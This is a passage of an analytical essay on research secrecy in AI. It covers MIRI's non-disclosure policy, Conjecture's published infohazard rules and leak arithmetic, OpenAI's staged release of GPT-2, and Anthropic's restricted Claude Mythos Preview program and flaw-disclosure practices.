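Soares wrote that he was conveying "what I believe, but not necessarily why", rather than making an argument that would persuade any rational person to adopt the same policy. He mentioned "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between a listener's views and the speaker's. He wrote that many people find MIRI's outlook weird or wrong at first, and that some come to agree with it after months or years of exposure. For readers who thought they might come to agree, he recommended workshops, as well as two non-fiction books and a Harry Potter novel by Yudkowsky.

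Soares was honest in presenting a summary of his opinions as just that, rather than as a proof. Inferential distance is also real, since no one can explain an advanced result to a beginner in a paragraph. But appealing to it is a poor defence against criticism, because it can account for any disagreement, even when a critic has understood MIRI and found a mistake. The agreement of people who have spent years in a group doesn't settle whether its views are right, because those who remain unconvinced tend to leave. Soares acknowledged that MIRI's supporters might have been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Outsiders could have checked this more easily if they had seen more of the research.

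MIRI told outsiders much more about its policy than Yudkowsky had told LessWrong's members about the basilisk in 2010. Outsiders knew that the policy existed, roughly what it covered, and why MIRI wanted it. But Soares never specified who would decide whether to release research, what evidence that decision would require, or how a researcher could appeal it. The AI company Conjecture later published much more detailed rules for its own secrets.

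Researchers could negotiate exceptions to this default. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed on one for his research agenda. A commenter under his post thought that if everyone involved in a project considered it obviously safe to publish, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. This approach relies on the judgement of people who want to publish. McMillan and Abelson would probably have passed the same test in 1940, since they published their letter on uranium without treating it as dangerous.

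### Reception

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research. The headline was exaggerated, since MIRI went on publishing some of its work. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the decision was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing.

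The response on LessWrong was mixed. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement, and the commenter Ben Pace found the argument about focus convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said he had learned to be alone during three years of isolated work. Pace also called the policy a very bad strategy for building a field, though he thought it made sense for an organisation devoted entirely to research. David Manheim recognised the problem of mental walls from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea.

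The objections came largely from people who might have used MIRI's work. Donald Hobson pointed out that many future researchers were still students, who learned the subject and tested their own ability by reading what MIRI published. He suggested that MIRI put even rough scraps online once it was confident they were safe. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on closely related problems and feared duplicating insights that MIRI already had, but he still thought the policy might be beneficial.

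A third commenter, John Maxwell, mentioned that NASA has had three teams write the same software separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The deployed system runs all three versions and follows the majority. Secrecy can help keep research groups independent, but this independence is useful only if the groups eventually compare their results.

### The research fails

MIRI's first review after the announcement showed how secrecy makes research harder to evaluate. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older mathematical programme, had publicly predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018. The published results fell short of his predictions in three of five categories, but MIRI said that more of its work had been non-public than he expected, and that the scores did not represent its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not foresee what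 it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of their few ways of checking MIRI's expectations against its results.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the new research had made limited progress. In it, Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the work and looking for other approaches.

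This failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails in public too, and Soares had called the work "blue sky" research from the start. He also didn't list a lack of outside feedback among the possible causes. But if the theory was wrong, outside readers were the most likely to notice, and MIRI had given up most of their criticism in advance. The policy has therefore generated little of the data Clark hoped for. The community knows that one secretive project failed, but it can't compare the project with an open version or examine what went wrong.

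Publishing failed research can save other people time. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called MIRI's secrecy understandable but complained that for some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed, or why. Publishing a failure would also have been less risky in one respect than publishing a success, since few people would copy a method its inventors had abandoned. But a method that doesn't make AI easier to align might still make it more powerful, so the original worry remained.

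### Secrecy among colleagues

Taylor (2021), a former researcher, described her time at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, published that October. She also wrote about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. She left MIRI before the 2018 announcement, so she was describing earlier practices. By her account, MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as people there came to expect AGI sooner. She wrote that it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret project. An executive would put people in touch if their projects were similar.

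If her account is accurate, this rule worked against the main benefit Soares later claimed for secrecy. He wanted researchers to share ideas freely inside MIRI and consider the danger only before telling outsiders. Researchers who can't discuss a project with colleagues lose their criticism as well as the public's. Restricting knowledge inside an organisation makes leaks less likely, and governments do it routinely, but it also makes brainstorming harder.

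Taylor also said that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that discussing the subject would bring AGI closer. She suggested that taking such warnings seriously for over a year contributed to her belief, during a psychotic episode in October 2017, that her own thoughts could do terrible harm. She said psychedelic drugs also played a part. Her experience supports Soares's observation that fear of dangerous ideas can restrict people's thinking, but it suggests that a secretive workplace may increase that fear.

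The most prominent reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. He argued that a social circle critical of MIRI and CFAR, to which Taylor had belonged, was a better explanation for her breakdown and several others. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all his points, and later added that the central figure in that circle disagreed with him. The reply changed many readers' minds. Taylor reported in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that her first post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 on LessWrong, while Alexander's comment had reached 382. His comment disputed the cause of the breakdowns but did not contradict her description of the rules about secret projects. One person's recollection is limited evidence for those rules, but the votes don't refute it.

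### The turn to public communication

In 2018 MIRI said that it was doing research, not outreach. By 2024 it had reversed these priorities. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described several years of reconsidering its options after the engineering work of 2017 to 2020, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* named broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. It did not present the change as a judgement on secrecy.

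The update also called candid and honest communication a good default. An organisation can be frank about its opinions while keeping its technical results private, but such secrecy is awkward for one that asks the public to trust its expertise. In December 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, a commenter complained that it had kept most of its work from view and asked for a list of projects with their budgets. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours spent and the general type of work. This would be a sensible compromise, because donors could judge how MIRI used its money without learning technical secrets.

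A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI explained the research policy but not the missing lists. MIRI wanted the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. The employee considered MIRI's earlier mathematical work, most of it published, a great success, and said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The comparison slightly favours openness, although published work has an advantage when people measure success by influence.

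MIRI does not appear to have announced an end to the policy. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, a January 2023 forum post by an outside author, said the policy had been in force for more than four years. The employee who answered the commenter in 2025 said MIRI had adopted the closed-by-default stance "years ago" and did not say MIRI had dropped it. By then MIRI supported only a small amount of technical alignment research of its own, so the policy applied to little new work.

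## Conjecture's written secrecy rules

Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, published its secrecy rules in July 2022. *Internal Infohazard Policy* reproduces the company's internal document word for word, apart from a section on computer security. It covers who may know about a project, who can change that, and what happens to an employee who leaks. MIRI had been much less specific, telling outsiders that it would keep most of its results private but not who would decide on the exceptions.

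Conjecture's founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and released them openly. They expected some of their alignment research at Conjecture to reveal ways to make AI more capable. They published the rules so that outsiders could hold them to account and suggest improvements. They also hoped that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other with secrets. Reviewers of the drafts included Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Vanessa Kosoy, who had called for an AI infohazard policy in a forum post two years earlier. The reviewers disagreed about some of the content.

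### What the rules cover

The rules apply only to information that would directly speed up progress towards AGI. Conjecture explicitly excluded information that would merely damage its reputation or cause bad publicity. This limit is useful because an organisation can easily persuade itself that an embarrassing fact is dangerous. But the rules do not separate hazards from trade secrets, since a venture-funded company would also want to keep a faster training method from its competitors.

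Conjecture listed five examples of information that its staff should presume to be hazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster
2. a new technique that does so
3. a new theory that leads to such a technique
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are attention hazards. Anyone can read the published paper, but most papers on faster training turn out to be unimportant, and a rival who hears that Conjecture has singled one out knows which one to study. The rules cover a narrow subject strictly, because an employee can give something away just by praising a paper. One commenter asked how to answer a friend who doubted that AGI was close, since a convincing answer might have to mention capabilities, and the rules don't cover this case.

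Conjecture designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies.

### Secret, private and public

Conjecture gives each project one of three secrecy levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation. Conjecture advised its staff to use this level sparingly because the boundaries of a group are vague. Anyone may know about a public project.

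Every secret or private project has an "access document", which lists the people or groups who know about it and includes a whitelist of facts that members may share more widely. Everything else about a secret project is secret, even if it seems harmless. Conjecture accepted that this would hide more than necessary. It preferred a few large secrets to many small ones, because people lose track of what they may say when they have to remember a hundred separate facts.

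One person, the "infohazard coordinator", knows about every project. This was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. If he could not do the job, it would pass to the other two founders, Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black, and then to a research lead. Everyone else learns about projects only on a "need to know" basis. Staff may tell colleagues that they are working on something secret, but ideally nobody else should know how many secret projects there are or who works on them.

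### The leak calculation

Conjecture justified these short lists with a calculation. If each person independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that n people all keep them is p^n. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people, and the same formula gives the results for five.

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
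| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. In the top row, such secrets stay safe about three times in four, so the conclusion is too strong for that case. Nobody has measured which row describes a real company.

The formula also assumes that people keep or leak a secret independently, so it exaggerates the risk that anything gets out when colleagues tend to be careful or careless together. Conjecture's list of risk factors includes long-running projects and particularly frightening ones, and these affect everyone on a project at once. Suppose a project is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, nobody leaks, and if it goes badly, each of 30 people independently has a 90% chance of keeping the secret. Each person's overall chance is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep the secret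 is 52%, compared with the formula's 21%.

Using one probability for everybody has the opposite effect. If 29 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret and the thirtieth has a 50% chance, the average is just over 97%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 45% chance of no leak, but the true chance is 37%. Leaving the one careless person off the list would double the true chance to 75%, so who is on a list may matter more than how long it is.

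Dividing a company into small projects protects secrets less than it appears to in the table. If 30 people work on six secret projects in groups of five, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, there is still a 79% chance that somebody leaks. However, a leak exposes one project instead of all six. The overall chance of a leak falls only if people find one secret easier to keep than six, as Conjecture believed they do.

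### One idea's passage through the rules

Suppose a Conjecture employee is working on a public project, a tool for examining what a neural network has learned. She realises that the tool might also identify useless training data, which would let people train networks faster. Conjecture gave its staff advice for situations like this.

A Conjecture researcher with a new idea must first decide whether it needs protection. If unsure, she should assume it does and talk privately to the project leader or the coordinator. She may discuss the idea freely if she thinks it would help alignment and has a very small chance of boosting capabilities. But the rules also require secrecy for any new project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities, which would include nearly everything an AI company does. Her decision therefore depends on her own estimate of the risk, and nobody checks that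 estimate if she decides the risk is negligible.

If she asks for a secret project, the rules require Leahy to accept unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. He and the project leader discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it, and who should know. They then create the access document and move any notes into a restricted folder.

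If she now wants help from a colleague, she has to raise this with the project leader, tell every member and give them a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto a newcomer whom all the members want, though he is supposed to do so only if he knows something they don't.

If a researcher from another organisation describes a similar idea to a Conjecture researcher at a conference, she may listen and find out how far he has got, but she can't contribute, even if they might never meet again. Conjecture called the delay "a feature and not a bug". The arrangement is rather one-sided, and other researchers might share less if they noticed this.

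If her experiments show that the idea is harmless, she will want to release it. This is much harder than making it secret was.

| Change of level | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| New project to secret | The coordinator, who needs a reason to refuse |
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
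| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader |
| Public to private | Nobody, since Conjecture advises against it |

The rules don't list a way to move a project directly from secret to public, so making a secret project public requires two rounds of unanimous consent. Outsiders also have to learn enough about the project to judge it.

Each member has a veto. If each of ten members has a 95% chance of approving a harmless release, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. One commenter pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people at Conjecture learn it, when it should become easier, since a widely known secret is worth less. Another opposed consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast and preferred to let one person decide, perhaps allowing several colleagues together to overturn the decision. The same commenter expected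 outside reviewers to take months over a task that should take days, and suggested that they agree in advance to answer within a month.

Conjecture was cautious because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. Requiring eight of the ten members to agree would still be cautious, and it would approve a harmless release about 99% of the time under the same assumptions.

If the idea works very well, the project stays secret, and Conjecture might also make the original tool secret, though other people may already have copies. Conjecture warned that hiding something already public could draw more attention to it (the Streisand effect) and advised doing so only for particularly sensitive information.

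### Being honest about having secrets

Conjecture asked its staff to practise "meta-honesty", which means being open about the fact that they keep secrets, and why, without revealing the secrets. Employees should not volunteer that they are hiding something, but if someone asks directly, they should say that they follow an infohazard policy and explain why.

Conjecture's practical advice does not always fit this principle. It told staff that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to talk about other work. That is compatible with meta-honesty if nobody has asked, but an employee who changes the subject after a direct question is being evasive.

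The advice for conferences is better. An employee who is asked about Conjecture's research should describe the public projects, and may add that there are private and secret ones, even if she works on none of them. If everyone gives this answer, listeners can't tell from it who has secrets. One commenter suggested also preparing approved statements for staff to rehearse, so that nobody has to work out mid-conversation what a sentence might reveal. The commenter admitted that the collection of statements would itself be highly sensitive.

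Publishing the policy was itself an act of meta-honesty, and more useful than anything an employee could say in conversation. Anyone could read what Conjecture meant to hide and why, whereas LessWrong's members in 2010 had to guess whether Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. But readers still had to trust Conjecture that the secret projects fitted the description.

### Leaks and mistakes

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that restated its secrecy rules. It would immediately dismiss anyone who broke the rules on purpose, including senior executives. No such penalty applied between organisations, where Conjecture relied on reputation instead. Alignment is a small field, and anyone who leaked would lose their reputation for good.

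Conjecture treated mistakes leniently, especially in the first few months, because it wanted staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. An employee who accidentally revealed a secret was supposed to speak to the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. This is sensible, since a hurried request for silence might signal to them that the information is important.

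The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, which determines whether the employee keeps her job. Everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached the decision. If Leahy himself were accused, Alfour would decide, and Conjecture might bring in outsiders.

Conjecture also recognised that secrecy would be hard on its staff, who were generally young, mostly immigrants, and friends mainly with one another. It considered giving people on secret projects some open work as well, or telling a trusted friend the outline of a project so they had someone to talk to, but it did not promise either. It also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets. This gives employees a reason to hide the strain, even though Conjecture believed that stressed and isolated people are more likely to leak.

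### Weak points in the design

The policy is vaguest about what counts as a hazard. A LessWrong commenter called it a process document because, apart from its five examples, it doesn't help anyone decide whether an idea is dangerous, or why. Conjecture replied, in effect, that people usually can't tell beforehand which hazards would do serious damage, and promised to write better guidelines after a few months' trial. The copy on the company's website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), omits that promise. It also omits the names of possible outside reviewers, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, but still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources".

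These rules gave Leahy a great deal of power. He knew every secret, settled disputes about who could join a project and judged whether a leak was deliberate. He still had to follow the same whitelists as everyone else and could not release a secret against the wishes of a project's members. But nobody else knew about all the projects, so nobody could tell whether he treated them consistently. One commenter suggested that a second person should know everything, so that Leahy would have someone to discuss the company's whole strategy with. The commenter also worried that a busy coordinator would delay research, and proposed deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing a private project, two days for adding someone to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on a change of level.

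Another weakness is that staff, by default, share information about secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing. Conjecture knew that writing is better for coordination but preferred speech because written copies persist, and a Google document keeps deleted passages in its editing history. The access document lists who knows a secret, but the rules don't require anyone to record why it became one. The company reviewed the policy every quarter, when staff could discuss problems and project leaders could update their lists. Without a record of reasons, staff at these reviews can't establish whether past decisions were sound. A short note explaining each decision, kept in the project's restricted folder, would solve this at little extra risk.

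Conjecture also did not provide a protected channel for reporting wrongdoing, an omission that the commenters did not mention. An employee who thinks a secret project is reckless can complain to senior management, or to two colleagues who volunteered to listen to people's worries about their mental health, but she may not describe the project to anyone who isn't on its list. If she tells a regulator, she has leaked intentionally, and the executive whose decision she is questioning judges her case. Conjecture wrote that it would not fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared something particularly egregious. But this assurance appears in a passage about mistakes, and it is unclear whether it would cover a deliberate report to an outsider. A review committee with outside members could hear such complaints without making the research public.

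### Other groups and the policy's end

Anthropic took a different approach from both MIRI and Conjecture. According to a statement quoted on LessWrong, it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. This gives some idea of the grounds for a decision, which Conjecture's rules hardly do, but not of who makes it or how anyone could challenge it. A commenter noted that Anthropic's procedure was less public than Conjecture's, and thought OpenAI was doing something similar but knew of no policy there.

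Forums faced a similar problem. In March 2020, during the coronavirus outbreak, somebody asked Ben Pace whether he should delete a LessWrong post that criticised the CDC, the American public health agency. Pace spent a few hours writing an answer and published it as *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* because he thought it would help to state some of the current policies openly. Written rules can spare moderators from working out the principles during a crisis.

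Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a forum post from June 2023, quotes the company as saying that many had been "verbally supportive" but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. One of Conjecture's main reasons for publishing its policy was to create a shared understanding between organisations, which the policy could not do without partners.

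In 2022, one commenter asked for a follow-up after six months, but noted that an honest report might itself leak something. Conjecture does not appear to have published the results of any quarterly review, so outsiders can't tell how many projects became secret, how often people leaked, or whether the company ever released a secret project. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI. The published rules don't cover what happens to secrets when the company closes. Releasing one still requires the consent of every project member, who may soon be working for different employers.

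## Withholding a language model: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Conjecture published its rules about secrets without describing the secrets, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a new model in detail and then declined to release it. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce large amounts of fake text, but had little evidence that anyone would. Anthropic feared that attackers would use Mythos Preview to break into computers, and the model had already found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

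### OpenAI's fears about GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and it writes by predicting one word after another. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced the model with samples several paragraphs long. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

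OpenAI listed four ways people might use GPT-2 maliciously: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into revealing information such as passwords). It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

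OpenAI called the decision to withhold the model an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce and release the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It did not specify what evidence would persuade it to release the model, and it presented no experiment testing whether GPT-2's text would deceive anyone.

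### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its original stance. It now planned to publish a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one before the next appeared.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the model OpenAI released | Readers' average credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Not in the survey |
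| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The credibility scores come from a survey by outside researchers Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain.

OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model, while others could generate text with it through a secure interface. To help people build detectors, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each model. By November, its detector could identify the largest model's text about 95% of the time.

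That detector would be of limited use where machine-written posts are rare. If one post in a hundred came from a machine, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, only 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so the delay had not produced an adequate one.

### Students reproduce the model

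By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, announced that he would publish his replication of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that people outside the big laboratories could build one.

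These replications are rare evidence of how quickly others can reproduce a withheld AI result. There were more than five in about six months. Yet when OpenAI released its third model in August, it knew of no group that had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Restraint by other groups therefore delayed publication considerably. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, the fake news generator, also held back their largest models for a time. But the restraint lasted only until one group disagreed, as expected under the unilateralist's curse.

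OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Other organisations had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to provide a complete test case of a staged release.

### Misuse and credibility

OpenAI looked for misuse by watching online forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. These people knew little about machine learning, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone was writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning was a minor attention hazard,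 because it interested people who might otherwise never have heard of GPT-2 but who couldn't do much with it.

OpenAI could not see what skilled criminals or governments did in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse also doesn't prove that withholding the model worked, because the Brown students' version had been public since August and OpenAI had found no significant misuse by November. A better explanation is that few people on these forums had both the skill and the motive to use such a model.

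Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing, and each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology of the writing it was trained on.

Kreps and McCain studied whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, a person chose the most convincing samples, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The later survey did not use this selection. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program cleaned up the results. About 200 people per model then each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. One reader noticed that a story described two long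 nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody said they thought a machine had written what they read.

The largest model scored 0.19 points more than the next largest, which was not a statistically significant difference. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest model. That was reasonable once the 774-million-parameter version was public, but a staged release can make every step look small. The total rise from the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points, over four times the final step. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could release a dangerous model through a series of steps that each seemed safe. It could avoid this by deciding in advance what level of risk would make it stop.

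The survey also measured whether people believed the text, not how much harm it would do. People were writing plausible fake news long before GPT-2, so the model's danger depended on two things the survey didn't measure: how much cheaper it made fake news to produce, and whether anyone wanted that much more of it.

### The charge of publicity

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academics who study language processing as largely negative. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. In Twitter responses collected by Packt Hub, AI researcher Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model needlessly inflated its importance and prevented anyone from replicating it, and researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and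 obstructing science. Whittlestone and Ovadya reported that Zachary Lipton suggested the decision was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy.

OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

OpenAI benefited from the attention, and its post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, but this doesn't establish its motive. It later spent months looking for misuse and published findings that weakened its own warning, which counts against the theory that it only wanted publicity. The critics' stronger point was that outsiders couldn't check whether the full model was dangerous, because in February they had only the smallest model and a set of samples that OpenAI had chosen by hand.

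### Publication norms and structured access

OpenAI had largely followed existing advice on explaining its decision. A year earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had urged researchers to take misuse seriously and asked anyone restricting publication to explain the restriction publicly. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, then worked on the release of GPT-2. The hostile reaction shows that an explanation may not earn much trust if nobody can test it. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought laboratories could reduce mistrust and confusion by coordinating how they communicate such decisions.

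In June 2019, OpenAI began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. In 2021, the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work, that laboratories consider these harms earlier in a project, and that conferences take them into account in peer review. These practices might have led OpenAI to consider misuse before it trained GPT-2, but they would not have determined when to release the model.

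Someone also has to choose who receives a restricted model. OpenAI chose its own partners, who might have worried that publishing unflattering results would lose them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make this choice. An independent board could protect testers who report such results, and it might think of uses that the company had overlooked.

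In his 2022 paper *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane, who had written about the offence-defence balance with Allan Dafoe, proposed an alternative to publishing a model. Under structured access, people send requests to a model on computers that the developer controls and receive its output, but they don't get a copy of the model. The developer can refuse a dangerous request, watch for misuse and cut off a user. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up these powers permanently, because people can copy the weights and run them on their own machines.

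Structured access also reduces the danger of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. If a developer sends copies of a model's weights to 200 partners and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, Conjecture's leak formula gives an 87% chance that at least one will. If the developer instead keeps the weights and gives partners passwords, it can cancel a stolen password.

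The drawback is that outside researchers depend on the developer. They usually can't examine the model's internal workings, and they can't repeat an experiment after the developer changes or withdraws the model.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to use this one first. It did not plan to make the preview generally available.

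Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised its partners up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more would join, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that an attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

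The biggest difference from GPT-2 is the choice of partners. Software maintainers can patch the flaws they learn about, so giving them Claude Mythos Preview early had a clear defensive purpose. No particular group could fix the problem of fake text, and OpenAI's main advice in 2019 was that the public should become more sceptical. Delaying GPT-2 gave people more time, but most had nothing specific to do with it.

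The arrangement still excluded most defenders. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. It could not release the model to all of them because it had not yet developed safeguards that would reliably block attackers without also blocking legitimate security work. In October it began letting security teams apply for three levels of access to its newer models.

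The restriction had some support outside the company. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

### Telling maintainers about the flaws

A software flaw found by an AI system is an information hazard too. Anthropic had a policy for disclosing such flaws before it announced Mythos Preview. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), last updated on 6 March, covers flaws in open-source software and in private software that Anthropic has permission to examine. For open-source projects, outside security firms help check the model's findings, and they and Anthropic report confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*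 (2026), the maintainers hear about a flaw privately and have time to fix it before Anthropic publishes the details.

At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic considered it irresponsible to describe these. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but changing even one letter of the document would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes its description of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written that exact description by April. This is a useful form of meta-honesty because it commits Anthropic to a claim that others can later check. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

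Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws it has reported. Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects affected | Known to be fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

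The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 97 repairs with more than 10,000 flaws. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Even so, the number of reported flaws with no known repair roughly tripled in five months. Some maintainers may have made repairs without telling Anthropic, but the model was clearly finding flaws faster than people could repair them. Anthropic had said in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

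The usual argument for publishing software flaws assumes that a patch will follow quickly, so slow repairs weaken it. Researchers often allow 90 days before going public, and the deadline pressures companies that might otherwise ignore a report. When thousands of reports reach volunteers at once, publishing on schedule could give attackers a long list of unpatched flaws. But if researchers delay publication, users don't learn that they are at risk.

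VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without appearing on its dashboard and that another 168 would reach it within a month. VulnCheck also thought the policy was inconsistent about when to publish. By November, Anthropic was publishing the details of flaws whose disclosure period had ended.

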